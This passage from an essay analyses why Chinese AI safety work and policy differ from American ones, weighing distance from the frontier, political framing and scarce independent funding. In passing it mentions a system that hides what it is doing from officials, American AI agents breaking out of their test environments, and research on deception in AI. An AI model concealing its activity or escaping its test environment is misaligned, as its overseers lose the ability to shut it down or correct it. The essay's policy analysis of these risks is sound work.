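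The same confidence may explain why Chinese companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit never published them. Labenz's best guess is that they see setting standards as the government's job and think it would be presumptuous to publish their own.

The weakness of this view is that the state's power stops at the border. A model that officials have deleted in China will still be on computers in other countries, where someone could use it to make a pathogen that eventually reaches China. Officials also can't shut down a system that has hidden what it is doing. Some officials seem to know this. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior official at the cyberspace regulator warned of "extreme loss of control".

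Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, favors China's distance from the frontier as the explanation for the difference. Chinese companies have less computing power and think a rapid takeoff is far away, so they and their regulators concentrate on problems they can already see. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) confirms the shortage of computing power, finding that Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad.

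Distance from the frontier is the explanation that best fits the timing. CAICT ranked loss of control lower because it seemed unlikely soon, and official concern grew after American AI agents broke out of their test environments and as Chinese models became more capable. ByteDance created its safety team at the same stage. But distance can't explain differences between people in the same country. University researchers are further from the frontier than company engineers, yet they warned of the dangers much earlier. Nor does distance fit the conference survey, in which Chinese respondents expected human-level machines far sooner than American respondents did, at a time when leading Chinese scientists were mostly enthusiastic about them.

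Another reason is political and has little to do with distance. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. A Chinese government could hold that position even if its models were the best in the world, and the American government now holds much the same position about its own progress.

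The lack of independent funding explains why so few people in China can make a career of safety research outside the state and the large companies. Even so, output rose to 50 or 60 papers a month with almost no independent money. Nor can the lack of funding fully explain official priorities, because the state has plenty of money and chooses what to spend it on. Those priorities, which include keeping civil society weak, are part of the reason independent funding is scarce.

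Even so, money is probably the easiest of these causes to change. Beijing could let a few approved foundations pay for safety research without repealing the Charity Law or giving up its control of content, and Chinese donors could present their gifts as support for science. Researchers would still have to avoid some subjects, but a Tsinghua graduate who would now take a job improving chatbots after a doctorate on deception in AI might be able to continue that research instead.
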